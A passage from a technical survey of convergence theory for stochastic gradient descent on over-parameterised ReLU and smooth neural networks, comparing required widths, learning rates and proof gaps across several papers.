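Oymak and Soltanolkotabi note that applying Azuma's inequality to log‖r‖ would require a very small learning rate. To see roughly why, suppose that each step changes log‖r‖² by at most Cη and lowers it by at least ηλ₀/2 on average. After N steps the total drift is at least Nηλ₀/2, and the random fluctuations are of order Cη√(N log(1/δ)). The drift exceeds the fluctuations once N is above order (C/λ₀)² log(1/δ), which does not depend on η. Until then log‖r‖² could rise by as much as CηN, so η must be at most of order 1/(CN) to keep the weights in the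 ball. For batches of one, C can be of order n^1.5, which gives a learning rate of order λ₀²/n^4.5 up to the logarithm, whereas the mean contraction needed only λ₀/n².

Cai and colleagues observed in 2019 that existing convergence results for SGD on over-parameterised networks usually relied on steps so small that the noise vanished and SGD behaved like full-batch descent. Such small steps lower the probability of failure but slow convergence, and a proof that depends on them gives little information about SGD at ordinary learning rates.

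### Initialisation randomness and sampling randomness

SGD has two sources of randomness, the starting weights and the batches, and a complete guarantee has to deal with them in that order. First, with high probability over the starting weights, K is well-conditioned throughout the ball. Then, for any fixed starting weights for which this holds, the weights stay in the ball with high probability over the batches.

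The first part carries over from step 3 of the full-batch proof, whose bound on K holds for any path the weights take inside the ball. Tan and Vershynin's result has the same nested form, with random measurement vectors in place of random starting weights. Sampling can also fail in two ways in their setting. The chance of leaving the good region depends on how close the initial estimate is to x, so reducing it requires a better start. The number of steps depends only logarithmically on the chance of converging too slowly inside the region, so running the algorithm a little longer reduces that chance.

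The two kinds of failure also call for different remedies. If the starting weights are good and each run succeeds with probability at least one half, ten runs from those weights with independently drawn minibatches all fail with probability below 0.1%. The training loss shows which runs have succeeded. Rerunning with fresh minibatches can therefore make up for the weak dependence on δ in Markov's inequality, but it gives no such guarantee if the starting weights are bad.

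## Deep ReLU networks: very large width and very small steps

Early convergence proofs for SGD on deep ReLU networks apply Azuma's inequality to the logarithm of the loss, which requires a very small learning rate. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, used this method to prove that SGD with any batch size reaches any target loss at a geometric rate. Their theorem holds for any depth and requires a width polynomial in the depth and in n.

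Li and Liang had already studied SGD on ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (2018). They showed that when the data come from well-separated clusters, SGD reaches a near-perfect fit that extends to new examples. Their proof controls the noise by using batches large enough for Hoeffding's inequality to keep the minibatch gradient close to its mean. The batch size in their convergence lemma grows like 1/v⁴, where v measures the largest average error remaining in any cluster. Halving v therefore multiplies the batch size by 16, and the argument cannot reach zero loss with any fixed batch size.

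### Separated data in place of λ₀

The network of Allen-Zhu and colleagues has H trained layers of m ReLU neurons each. The input and output layers keep their random starting values. Each trained weight is initially drawn from a Gaussian with variance 2/m. Multiplying by these weights doubles the squared length of a layer's input on average, and the ReLU halves it again, so signals keep roughly the same length at every depth. The output has no factor 1/√m, so the entries of K are about m times larger than in the networks of Du and colleagues. The learning rates η are smaller by the same factor, so mη is the number to compare with earlier results.

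The inputs have length one, and any two of them are at least a distance φ apart. They also share the same last coordinate, which acts as a bias and rules out a pair of opposite inputs x and −x. For one hidden layer, these conditions are equivalent to λ₀ > 0. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) uses the bound λ₀ ≥ φ/(100n²), which turns Du and colleagues' n⁶/λ₀⁴ into n¹⁴/φ⁴. The bound can be loose. For two inputs at an angle of 0.1 radians, it gives 0.00025, but λ₀ is about 0.018. In a deep network, the limiting Gram matrix is defined recursively, and it is hard to tell how its smallest eigenvalue depends on n and H. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid this question by bounding the gradient directly.

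### A lower bound on the gradient

The gradient for neuron s in the last trained layer is the sum of rᵢaₛhᵢ over the examples on which the neuron is active. Here hᵢ is the output of the layer below on example i, and aₛ is the neuron's output weight.

Now take the example with the largest error. For a fraction of the neurons of order φ/n, the product wₛ·hᵢ is close to zero on this example but not on any other. A tiny random change in wₛ then switches the neuron on or off for this example alone, and the gradient jumps by rᵢaₛhᵢ. It cannot be small on both sides of the jump. (Du and colleagues used the same kind of jump to show that λ₀ is positive.) Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who took the idea from Li and Liang, split off a small independent part of the random starting weights to supply the tiny change. Summing over the neurons gives

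‖∇L‖² ≥ c (φm/n) maxᵢ rᵢ² ≥ c (φm/n²) ‖r‖².

This is a PL inequality with φm/n² in place of λmin(K). One factor of n arises because suitable neurons are scarce, and the other comes from replacing the largest squared error with the average.

The argument so far applies to a fixed vector r, but during training r depends on the starting weights. A union bound over a fine grid of possible residuals extends the inequality to this case. The inequality also holds at other weights, as long as no layer's weight matrix has moved more than a small distance ω in spectral norm.

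### Semi-smoothness

A large gradient does not guarantee that a step along it lowers the loss. The usual proof that it does requires a smooth loss, for which the error of the linear approximation is at most a constant times the squared length of the step. The loss of a ReLU network has kinks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker inequality, which they call semi-smoothness. For weights W within ω of the start and a step V of length at most ω,

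L(W + V) ≤ L(W) + ∇L(W)·V + C₁ω^(1/3)H²√(nm log m)·√L(W)·‖V‖ + C₂nH²m‖V‖².

The third term is new and comes from neurons that flip. Both this term and the expected gain from following the gradient are proportional to the length of the step. Reducing the learning rate shrinks them by the same factor, so the only way to make the gain larger than the third term is to reduce ω, which requires a wider network.

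The exponent 1/3 comes from counting how many neurons flip. A movement of size ω in a weight matrix changes the inputs to the m neurons of that layer by a vector of length about ω. Each input is typically of size 1/√m, and about ξm^1.5 of them are smaller than ξ. Flipping all of those takes a change of squared length about ξ³m^1.5. Setting this equal to ω² shows that a movement of size ω can flip about ω^(2/3)m neurons. Their combined effect on the output grows with the square root of their number, and therefore with ω^(1/3). Du and colleagues controlled the movement R of each neuron separately, so the fraction of neurons that could flip in their analysis was only of order R.

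Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that the norm of the product of the layers is at most of order √H, where H is the depth. Their final bounds are therefore polynomial in H, even without residual connections. Bounding each layer separately would again make the required width exponential in H.

### One bad batch and the size of the step

Combining the two inequalities and averaging over the next batch gives a contraction, as long as the weights are within ω of their start:

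E[L(k+1) | the past] ≤ (1 − cηφm/n²) L(k).

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also bound what the worst possible batch can do:

L(k+1) ≤ (1 + CηHmn^1.5/√b) L(k).

The possible rise in one step is larger than the average fall by a factor of order Hn^3.5/(φ√b). Ignoring constants, with 100 examples and batches of one, undoing one worst-case step could take more than ten million average steps.

By Jensen's inequality, log L also falls by at least cηφm/n² per step on average. Azuma's inequality limits the fluctuations around this drift, which can outweigh it at first. Their greatest possible lead is of order

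ηH²mn⁵ log²m / (bφ),

and the proof needs this to stay below a constant, so that the loss never rises by more than a constant factor. This sets the learning rate at order bφ/(n⁵H²m log²m). Guarding against an unbroken run of worst-case batches during the early phase would require a rate smaller by another factor of Hn^3.5/(φ√b).

Once this bound on log L holds at every step, the rest of the proof is deterministic. The loss bound limits the length of each step, and these lengths sum to order n^3.5 log m/(φ√(bm)), which is smaller than ω when m is large enough.

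The printed proof has two fixable gaps. First, Azuma's inequality needs a limit on the falls of log L as well as on its rises, because a sequence that nearly always rises slightly and very rarely falls sharply can still have a falling mean. The proof gives only the limit on rises, but its bound on how fast the network's outputs change with the weights limits the falls to the same order. Second, the proof assumes that the weights stay within ω for the whole run and checks this at the end, which risks conditioning on future batches. Stopping the process at the first exit avoids this. Azuma's inequality applies to the stopped process, and the bound on the path length then shows that no exit occurs.

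### The theorem and its high powers

The resulting theorem has the following terms, for one output and up to constants. The width is at least a polynomial in n, H and 1/φ, divided by b. The learning rate is bφ/(n⁵H²m log²m). SGD then reaches loss ε within

(n⁷H² log²m / (bφ²)) · log(n log m/ε)

steps, with probability at least 1 − exp(−c log²m). This failure probability falls faster than any power of 1/m. Allen-Zhu and colleagues extend the result to convolutional networks and to a simple residual network.

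Their proof also gives an explicit width of n²⁴H¹²b/φ⁸, up to logarithmic factors, but the theorem has b in the denominator. Deriving the width from the conditions in the proof gives n²⁵H¹²/(bφ⁸), which agrees with the theorem and, at b = n, equals the n²⁴H¹²/φ⁸ of their full-batch result.

The powers of n and H in the required width come from the same calculation. The flip term must stay below the gain from the gradient, which requires ω^(1/3) to be at most of order φ/(n³H²). Cubing this gives the radius, φ³/(n⁹H⁶). The path length shrinks only like 1/√m, so the width needed to keep the path inside the radius scales as the inverse square of the radius. Together, the cubing and squaring raise n³H² to the sixth power, giving n¹⁸H¹². The path length contributes the remaining n⁷/b.

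The theorem also assumes that φ is at most of order 1/H. Even if the data are better separated, one must use φ = c/H, and the factor 1/φ⁸ then multiplies the required width by another factor of order H⁸.

For 1,000 examples and batches of one, the factor n²⁵ alone is 10⁷⁵. The required step size is also far smaller than those used in practice. A pass through the data takes n/b minibatch steps, and n/b times the SGD learning rate equals the paper's full-batch rate, φ/(n⁴H²m), up to a factor of log²m. The theorem therefore covers SGD only when a whole pass moves the weights at most about as far as one full-batch step. The number of passes also matches that of full-batch descent up to logarithmic factors, so minibatches save no computation in this analysis.

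Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that practical training leaves the region their theorem covers. To see whether the theorem's two inequalities still hold there, they plotted the loss around SGD's path on the image dataset CIFAR-10, at six points between epochs 5 and 160. Each plot shows the loss along the gradient and along the direction of most negative curvature. The gradient remained large enough, and following it lowered the loss. These results are encouraging, but each plot covers only two directions out of millions.

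### Classification with fewer conditions on the data

Regression requires separation between all inputs, because nearly identical inputs may have different labels. For two-class classification, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018) requires a distance φ only between inputs with different labels. Its theorem still applies when two inputs with the same label are identical, whereas the Gram-matrix proof fails because K is singular. The condition is also more natural for large datasets, because φ does not shrink as n grows if the classes have a fixed margin between them, while the smallest distance between any two examples usually does.

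Their result covers a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so the weights have to keep moving, which affects the required width. In the full-batch theorem of Zou and colleagues, the slope of the loss ℓ shrinks roughly like ℓᵖ. For p below ½, the required width does not depend on the target loss ε. At p = ½, which corresponds to a PL inequality, it grows like log(1/ε), and above ½ like ε^(1−2p). Cross-entropy has p = 1, so the width grows like 1/ε.

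However, a network can classify every training example correctly without its loss approaching zero. With cross-entropy, an example is correctly classified once its own loss is below log 2, so an average loss below (log 2)/n guarantees this for all n examples. A width polynomial in n, H and 1/φ is therefore enough for zero training error, as Zou and colleagues prove for both full-batch gradient descent and SGD.

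### The price of noise

Zou and Gu return to regression and improve the analysis in two places. To bound the gradient from below, Allen-Zhu and colleagues used only the neurons near the boundary of the example with the largest error. Zou and Gu use the neurons near the boundary of every example, which raises the PL constant from order φm/n² to order φm/n.

Their second improvement is a tighter bound on the path length. In full-batch descent, a step of length η‖∇L‖ lowers the loss by at least η‖∇L‖²/2. Together with the PL inequality, this bounds the length of each step by a multiple of √L(k) − √L(k+1). These differences telescope, so the whole path is at most a multiple of √L(0), however many steps it takes. SGD has no such bound, because a long step can still raise the loss. Zou and Gu therefore go back to Azuma's inequality for log L and add up the worst-case step lengths.

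The table compares the theorems for networks with one output, leaving out constants, logarithms and the factor log(1/ε). Zou and Gu average the loss over the examples, so the table converts their learning rates to match the summed loss used here. For Allen-Zhu and colleagues, it gives the corrected SGD width.

| Theorem | Width | m × learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, full batch | n²⁴H¹²/φ⁸ | φ/(n⁴H²) | n⁶H²/φ² |
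| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, SGD | n²⁵H¹²/(bφ⁸) | bφ/(n⁵H²) | n⁷H²/(bφ²) |
| Zou and Gu, full batch | n⁸H¹²/φ⁴ | 1/(nH²) | n²H²/φ |
| Zou and Gu, SGD | n¹⁷H¹²/(b⁴φ⁸) | bφ/n⁴ | n⁵/(bφ²) |
| Zou and Gu, one hidden layer, full batch | n⁸/φ⁴ | 1/n | n²/φ |
| Zou and Gu, one hidden layer, SGD | n¹¹/(bφ⁵) | bφ/n⁴ | n⁵/(bφ²) |

Zou and Gu's theorem for deep SGD states a number of steps with a factor of log²(1/ε), but its proof gives only log(1/ε). The theorem's learning rate contains no H, although one of the lemmas requires a rate that decreases as 1/H². The theorem's rate meets this requirement only if H² is at most of order n log m.

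With a batch size of one, SGD on a deep network needs n⁹/φ⁴ times the width that full-batch descent needs. A factor of n³/φ comes from the longer path, and the remaining factor of n⁶/φ³ comes from a smaller permitted radius. The radius is smaller because the norm of a minibatch gradient can exceed that of the full gradient by a factor of up to order n/√(bφ), which enlarges the flip term without increasing the average gain. The required width again scales with the sixth power of this factor.

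Noise does not explain all of this gap. When b = n and the batch contains no repeats, SGD is full-batch gradient descent, but the SGD bound is still larger by a factor of n⁵/φ⁴. This is because the proof bounds the variance by a multiple of 1/b, which is not zero at b = n, and cannot use the telescoping sum.

For one hidden layer the gap is much smaller, n³/φ with a batch size of one. Each example's gradient is spread evenly enough over the neurons that Zou and Gu can bound each neuron's movement in a step separately. The flip term then involves ω^(2/3) instead of the deep version's ω^(1/3), and SGD can use the same radius as full-batch descent, so the remaining gap comes only from SGD's longer path.

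Zou and Gu give a weaker probability guarantee than Allen-Zhu and colleagues. Zou and Gu's success probability is 1 − O(1/n), and their theorem for deep networks is stated for the expected loss, although the proof also bounds the loss of individual runs. The proof allows each step a failure probability of order 1/m and adds these up, so m must be at least of order n times the number of steps. The number of steps grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the target loss, so no fixed width works for every target loss. For small batches, this condition matters only when ε is extremely small. Assigning smaller failure probabilities to later steps would remove the condition, because the drift in log L eventually outgrows the fluctuations.

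Most of the remaining width requirement comes from the kink in the ReLU. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that smooth activations make the semi-smoothness inequality unnecessary and would considerably lower the powers in the requirement.

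## Smooth networks: a gradient inequality near the starting point

If the activation is smooth, the loss is smooth too, and we no longer have to count flipped neurons to prove convergence. In *On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning*, Bassily, Belkin and Ma (2018) proved that, for a smooth loss, SGD with a constant learning rate reduces the expected loss exponentially fast if the model can fit every example and the PL inequality ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL holds for some μ > 0 at every setting of the weights. Neural networks do not satisfy the inequality everywhere, so later proofs establish it in a ball around the starting weights and show that SGD stays inside that ball.

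### One step under the PL inequality

Write L as the sum of the single-example losses Lᵢ = ½rᵢ². A function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Assume that each Lᵢ is β-smooth and that L is Λ-smooth. Λ is at most nβ, and in a linear model it is the largest eigenvalue of K. SGD moves the weights by −ηg, where g is n/b times the sum of the gradients in the batch. Smoothness gives

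L(w − ηg) ≤ L − η ∇L·g + ½Λη²‖g‖².

Now average over the batch. The mean of g is ∇L, so the middle term becomes −η‖∇L‖². If the b examples are independent draws, then

E‖g‖² = (n/b) Σᵢ‖∇Lᵢ‖² + (1 − 1/b)‖∇L‖².

A gradient step with learning rate 1/β on Lᵢ alone would lower Lᵢ by at least ‖∇Lᵢ‖²/2β. Since Lᵢ cannot become negative, ‖∇Lᵢ‖² ≤ 2βLᵢ, and the sum above is at most 2βL. Substituting this and the PL inequality gives

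E[L(k+1) | the past] ≤ [1 − 2μη + (Λη²/b)(nβ + (b − 1)μ)] L(k).

The bracket is smallest at the learning rate

η* = μb / (Λ(nβ + (b − 1)μ)),

where it equals 1 − μη*. For smaller η it is at most 1 − μη, and it stays below 1 until η reaches 2η*. Because the PL inequality holds everywhere, the one-step bound applies at every step, and E L(k) ≤ (1 − μη)ᵏ L(0) for any η up to η*.

In the earlier example with two data points, β = 1, μ = 0.1 and Λ = 1.9, so the limit 2η* is 0.053 for batch size 1. The exact calculation at r = (1, −1) gave 0.055, so the bound is nearly tight there.

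The η* above minimises the one-step bound of Bassily and colleagues. Their theorem states a different learning rate, which is too large for small batches. For batches of one it equals 2η*, and at that rate the bound guarantees no decrease.

### Where larger batches stop helping

As long as (b − 1)μ is small compared with nβ, η* is nearly proportional to b. Doubling the batch then halves the number of steps and leaves the number of gradient evaluations unchanged. Returns diminish around b = nβ/μ, where η* approaches the full-batch value 1/Λ. But if μ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, it is at most the average diagonal entry of K, which is at most β, so nβ/μ is at least n. According to this bound, larger batches therefore keep helping up to the size of the dataset.

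For strongly convex losses, *The Power of Interpolation* (2017), an earlier paper by the same three authors, instead obtains the learning rate b/(nβ + (b − 1)Λ), which levels off near b = nβ/Λ. The table compares the two cases for n = 1,000, β = 1, Λ = 100 and μ = 0.1, where the full-batch value 1/Λ is 0.01.

| Batch size | Learning rate, strongly convex | Learning rate, PL inequality |
|---|---|---|
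| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0000010 |
| 10 | 0.0053 | 0.000010 |
| 100 | 0.0092 | 0.000099 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.00091 |

In the convex case, a batch of ten allows half the full-batch learning rate. Under the PL inequality, a batch of one requires a learning rate smaller than in the convex case by a factor of the condition number Λ/μ, which is 1,000 here.

Bassily and colleagues left open whether this dependence on μ is necessary in general. They show that it isn't for linear models, by proving a version without μ in the learning rate for any strongly convex function of a linear map. The proof tracks the distance to a solution instead of the loss. The two-point example also shows that the dependence is unnecessary for linear models, since SGD converges there at η = 0.5.

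Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt (2018), in *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models*, make the learning rate independent of μ by also assuming strong growth, which means that E‖g‖² is at most ρ′‖∇L‖² for some constant ρ′. The one-step bound then guarantees a decrease for any η below 2/(ρ′Λ). However, interpolation and the PL inequality by themselves only give ρ′ = nβ/μ for batches of one, so the learning rate depends on μ again. *Aiming towards the minimizers* (2023) reported that all known results under the PL inequality still required shorter steps for SGD than for gradient descent, by a factor that depends on the condition number. In practice, the necessary reduction in step size seems to be much smaller. According to the same paper, with a constant learning rate of 0.1, minibatch SGD converges almost like full-batch gradient descent over the same number of iterations.

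### Small second derivatives keep K well-conditioned

Weights at which a network violates the PL inequality are easy to find. Suppose every neuron of a one-hidden-layer network has the same weight vector w. Then K is XXᵀ, where X is the n-by-d matrix of inputs, multiplied on both sides by a diagonal matrix with entries σ′(w·xᵢ). K has rank at most d, so it is singular whenever n > d, and the inequality then fails for some labels. Liu and colleagues argue that such points are rare, because in a model with p weights they expect the set where K is singular to have p − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole space. Their theorems therefore require the inequality only in a ball around the starting weights.

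The ball can be large because the second derivatives of a wide network are small. In a one-hidden-layer network with fixed output weights, no term of f multiplies weights from different neurons. The matrix of second derivatives thus has one block per neuron,

(1/√m) aₛσ″(wₛ·x) xxᵀ,

and zeros elsewhere. The spectral norm of such a matrix is the norm of its largest block, which is at most C/√m if |σ″| ≤ C. The gradient also has one piece of size 1/√m per neuron, but the squared lengths of its m pieces add up, so its total length remains of order one. Widening the network flattens the curvature without flattening the slope.

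*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020), an earlier paper by Liu, Zhu and Belkin, extends this to deep networks with a linear output layer. For H hidden layers with all weights trained, the norm of the second derivatives is of order ρ^(3H)/√m, up to logarithmic factors, throughout a ball of radius ρ.

Recall that if h bounds the second derivatives in the ball and ℓ bounds the norm of J, then K changes by at most 2ℓ√n·hρ. The reason is that each of the n rows of J changes by at most hρ, so J changes by at most √n·hρ, and J enters K = JJᵀ twice. Hence λmin(K) stays above μ in the whole ball if

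h ≤ (λmin(K(0)) − μ) / (2ℓ√n·ρ).

Substituting the bound on h for deep networks gives a width of order nρ^(6H+2)/(λmin(K(0)) − μ)². This formula treats ℓ as a constant because ℓ does not grow with the width, although ℓ can grow like √n. For one hidden layer with fixed output weights, h does not depend on ρ, and the width grows only like ρ².

The PL inequality can also hold when K varies a good deal. Suppose the network passes its output through another non-linear function whose slope is at least τ. This multiplies K on both sides by a diagonal matrix of slopes, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least τ² times what it was. K now varies with the slopes, even in a very wide network. Liu and colleagues conclude that a nearly constant K is sufficient for exponential convergence but not necessary.

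### The radius that SGD needs

For full-batch descent, a step has length at most ηℓ‖r(k)‖, and ‖r(k)‖² contracts by a factor of 1 − μη. Summing the geometric series gives a path no longer than

2ℓ‖r(0)‖/μ,

so the PL inequality is needed only within this distance of the start. The Liu and colleagues theorem for SGD asks for it in a ball of radius

2n√β ‖r(0)‖ / (μδ).

With the learning rate scaled as in this report, η must be at most μb/(nβ(n²β + (b − 1)μ)). SGD then stays in the ball and converges to an exact fit with probability at least 1 − δ over the batches, and the expected loss shrinks by a factor of 1 − μη per step. This learning rate is smaller than the one-step bound requires. Even with Λ replaced by its upper limit nβ, η* has nβ where the theorem has n²β, so the theorem's rate is up to n times smaller.

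The larger radius comes from bounding the expected length of the path. A minibatch step has expected length at most ηn√(2β E L(k)), and these bounds sum to at most 2n√β‖r(0)‖/μ over all steps. Markov's inequality then contributes the factor 1/δ. The learning rate cancels in the sum, as in the earlier path-length argument. The radius does not depend on the batch size either, because the proof bounds the length of the averaged gradient by the average of the individual lengths, which ignores any cancellation between examples in a batch.

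The SGD radius exceeds the full-batch one by a factor of n√β/(ℓδ). If all the gradients have length √β, then ℓ² lies between β and nβ, and the factor is between √n/δ and n/δ. Part of this factor comes from a loose step in the proof, which bounds the loss on a random example by the total loss L, although its average is only L/n. Using the average would reduce the factor by √n, leaving √(nβ)/(ℓδ). Here √(nβ)/ℓ is the ratio of the typical length of a rescaled single-example gradient to the greatest possible length of the full gradient. This ratio is 1 when all the gradients are parallel and √n when they are orthogonal.

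The width formula raises this factor to the power 6H + 2. If n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the factor is at least 100. With all weights trained, SGD then needs at least 10¹⁶ times the width that full-batch descent needs for one hidden layer, and at least 10²⁸ times for two. With one hidden layer and fixed output weights, the factor is only squared, so the ratio of widths is at least 10⁴. Liu and colleagues do not write out a width for SGD, but remark that a similar result holds with a different rate and different constants.

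Their proof also has a gap. It first assumes the PL inequality everywhere, derives the bound on the path, and then drops the assumption outside the ball on the grounds that most runs never leave it. But the expected loss in that bound averages over all runs, including those that have left the ball and may no longer be converging. The restricted expectation described earlier fixes this with the same radius, but the exponential rate then holds only for the loss averaged over runs still in the ball, not for the unconditional E L(k). A later section covers a finite-width variant of the argument.

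Liu and colleagues also relax the PL inequality for models that cannot fit their data exactly, requiring it only where the loss exceeds some ε. A similar argument then shows that SGD reaches a loss of about ε. They conjecture that many large models trained on equally large datasets meet this relaxed condition and behave as if over-parameterised until training stops.

### Shallow networks with more than n² weights

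Much smaller widths are possible for one hidden layer. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, work with the singular values of J, the Jacobian, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K. They train only the hidden weights, and they give exactly half of the output weights a positive sign. Their output weights also scale with the labels. For labels of typical size one this is the usual factor 1/√m. The activation has |σ′| and |σ″| at most B, and λ₀ is again the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting Gram matrix. The proof rests on three bounds:

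- **Largest singular value.** It never exceeds B‖X‖. K is the entrywise product of XXᵀ and a matrix of averages of σ′, and a theorem of Schur bounds the largest eigenvalue of such a product.
- **Smallest singular value at the start.** It is at least √(λ₀/2) with probability 1 − 1/n once m exceeds 20B²‖X‖² log n/λ₀. A matrix version of Chernoff's inequality treats K as a sum of m independent matrices, which avoids bounding its n² entries one by one.
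- **Change in J.** Moving the weights by a distance ρ changes J by at most B‖X‖ρ/√m in spectral norm.

Full-batch descent moves at most 4‖r(0)‖/α if the smallest singular value stays above α. This distance involves the square root of an eigenvalue, where the radius of Liu and colleagues has the eigenvalue itself. Take α = √(λ₀/8), half the bound at the start. The change in J over the whole distance must not exceed α, and since ‖r(0)‖ is of order √n, this requires

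√m ≥ C√n ‖X‖/λ₀.

For well-spread inputs with n ≥ d, ‖X‖² is about n/d and λ₀ is roughly constant, so the condition becomes √(md) ≥ Cn. Since md is the number of trained weights, the network needs on the order of n² trained weights. Ignoring constants, 1,000 inputs in 100 dimensions require about 10⁴ neurons, compared with 10¹² under the earlier n⁴ bound.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove this scaling for the softplus activation and random inputs on the unit sphere, with n between d and a multiple of d². They bound λ₀ from below by (E[gσ′(g)])² times the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries (xᵢ·xⱼ)², where g is a standard Gaussian. The expectation is about 0.207 for softplus but zero for tanh, because the derivative of tanh is even. Tanh therefore requires a version of the bound with higher powers of xᵢ·xⱼ, which they also describe.

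The condition still requires more neurons than training needs in practice. In their experiments with full-batch gradient descent on 100 or 200 random inputs with random labels, training began to succeed close to md = n. They also point out that about n neurons suffice, up to logarithmic factors, if one leaves the hidden weights at their random values and fits only the output layer by ordinary least squares. When n is much larger than d, the theorem requires n/d times as many neurons to train the hidden layer as this simpler method does.

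### The theorem for SGD

For batches of one, the theorem has a parameter ν ≥ 3 that trades speed for reliability. Write λ₀ for the lower bound just described. In the present scaling, the learning rate is at most λ₀/(9νnB⁴‖X‖²). With high probability over the starting weights, there is an event E over the draws of examples, with probability at least about 1 − 4/ν, on which the weights stay within a distance of order ν√n from the start. At the largest permitted learning rate,

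E[‖r(k)‖² 1{E}] ≤ (1 − λ₀²/(144νnB⁴‖X‖²))ᵏ ‖r(0)‖².

This is again a restricted expectation. The proof uses the authors' 2018 theorem for general nonlinear models, so the correction described earlier, from 4/ν to roughly 28/ν, also applies here.

For well-spread inputs, this takes on the order of ν(n²/d) log(1/ε) steps to reach a relative error ε. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi count (n/d) log(1/ε) passes through the data and call this on par with full-batch descent. That is right for a fixed ν, but the number of passes grows in proportion to ν, and a failure probability of 1% requires ν = 400 even with the original constant.

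The printed theorem also keeps the full-batch condition on the width, which does not contain ν, even though the weights may now move ν times as far and the bound on the change in J grows with the distance. Keeping the smallest singular value above α throughout the larger ball requires √(md) ≥ Cνn, so the required width grows like 1/δ². This is still far better than the width that the radius of Liu and colleagues would give, because there is no additional power of n. The 2018 supermartingale tracks the distance of the weights from the start, which can be much smaller than the length of a random path.

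### What the smooth activation is needed for

Liu and colleagues assume a twice-differentiable activation but expect their results to hold for ReLU as well. Several steps do carry over unchanged.

| Step of the proof | What it needs | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| PL inequality | Lower bound on λmin(K) | Unchanged |
| Noise proportional to the loss | Bounded σ′ | Unchanged, since ‖∇Lᵢ‖² = 2KᵢᵢLᵢ |
| λmin(K) at the start | Bounded σ′ | Unchanged |
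| λmin(K) in the ball | Bounded σ″ | A count of flips, with a smaller radius |
| Decrease of the loss in one step | Bounded σ″ | A bound on how much J varies in the ball |
| Path length | Contraction inside the ball | Unchanged |

To bound the eigenvalue in the ball, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that, for a given input, at most q of the m neurons are likely to start within q/2m of their boundary. Moving the weights by less than q^1.5/2m then flips fewer than 2q neurons. The permitted radius is of order λ₀/‖X‖² times the radius in the smooth case, and the width for full-batch descent rises from n‖X‖²/λ₀² to n‖X‖⁶/λ₀⁴. For well-spread inputs this width is n⁴/d³, or a million neurons in the example with 1,000 inputs.

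The one-step decrease for full-batch descent then requires no smoothness. The new residual is r − ηJ̄Jᵀr, where J̄ is the average of J along the step. If J̄ and J differ by at most a small multiple of √λ₀, the error (J̄ − J)Jᵀr is too small to cancel the decrease, because both depend on the length of the gradient Jᵀr.

SGD is harder to analyse. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi say that an analogous theorem holds for ReLU but do not state it. On a random batch, the error depends on the length of the minibatch gradient, which on average can be as large as B√n‖r‖, while the guaranteed gain is only of order λ₀‖r‖². A direct estimate therefore requires J̄ − J to be of order λ₀/√n. With a smooth activation, J̄ − J is proportional to η, so a smaller learning rate is enough. A ReLU neuron that flips changes J by order 1/√m however short the step, so this argument needs a smaller ball instead. By the same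 count of flips, shrinking the ball multiplies the required width by a further factor of order (n/λ₀)³.

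## Keeping the iterates in a ball when the noise shrinks with the loss

The proofs so far use a very wide network to obtain a PL inequality near the starting weights. Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a convergence criterion that does not mention width. Take a ball of radius R around the starting weights, and let α be the largest number for which ‖∇L‖² ≥ αL throughout it, so α is 2μ in the earlier notation. The criterion is

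4L(0) < R²α.

The proof bounds the length of the path. Under gradient flow, √L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖²/(2√L), which is at least (√α/2)‖∇L‖. Since ‖∇L‖ is the speed of the weights, the path is at most 2√L(0)/√α long, which is less than R by the criterion. The weights therefore never leave the ball, and they converge to a point with zero loss. The proof does not assume that such a point exists. Gradient descent with small enough steps behaves the same way.

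A network can meet the criterion through a small initial loss, a large α or a large R. Wide networks with smooth activations meet it through a large R, because the radius within which K stays well-conditioned grows with the width. Chatterjee's example, a network of any fixed depth and width, relies on a large α. The first-layer weights and all biases start at zero, the other hidden weights are positive, and the output weights are at least some large number A. Every initial prediction is zero, so L(0) depends only on the labels, while α grows like A². The inputs must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as data points, and a single hidden neuron can fit such data exactly.

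*Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition* (An and Lu, 2023) extends Chatterjee's theorems to SGD.

### Four assumptions

1. The criterion 4L(0) < R²α holds for some R > 1.
2. In a region slightly larger than the ball, ∇L changes by at most C times the distance moved. Since L is non-negative, this gives ‖∇L‖² ≤ 2CL in the ball.
3. L is at least some M₀ > 0 in the outer shell of the ball, at distances between R − 1 and R from the start.
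4. The minibatch gradient g averages to ∇L, and its variance is at most σL. Here σ is a constant, not the activation function.

The noise model in the fourth assumption comes from Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type*.

### Contraction on runs still in the ball

Let 1ₖ equal 1 if the weights have been in the ball at every step from 0 to k, and 0 otherwise. If a step −ηg ends in the ball, smoothness gives

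L(k+1) ≤ L(k) − η∇L·g + ½Cη²‖g‖².

To use this only where it holds, An and Lu multiply both sides by 1ₖ₊₁. But 1ₖ₊₁ depends on the next batch, which would bias the average of g. They therefore replace it with the larger indicator 1ₖ, which depends only on past batches. This can only increase the right-hand side, because that side is never negative. Its smallest value over all possible g is L − ‖∇L‖²/2C, which is at least zero by the second assumption.

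This variant of the earlier stopping-time argument uses the smoothness inequality only for steps that end inside the ball, so it does not need Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's outer region.

Averaging over the batch replaces ∇L·g by ‖∇L‖², which is at least αL, and ‖g‖² by at most (2C + σ)L. The result is

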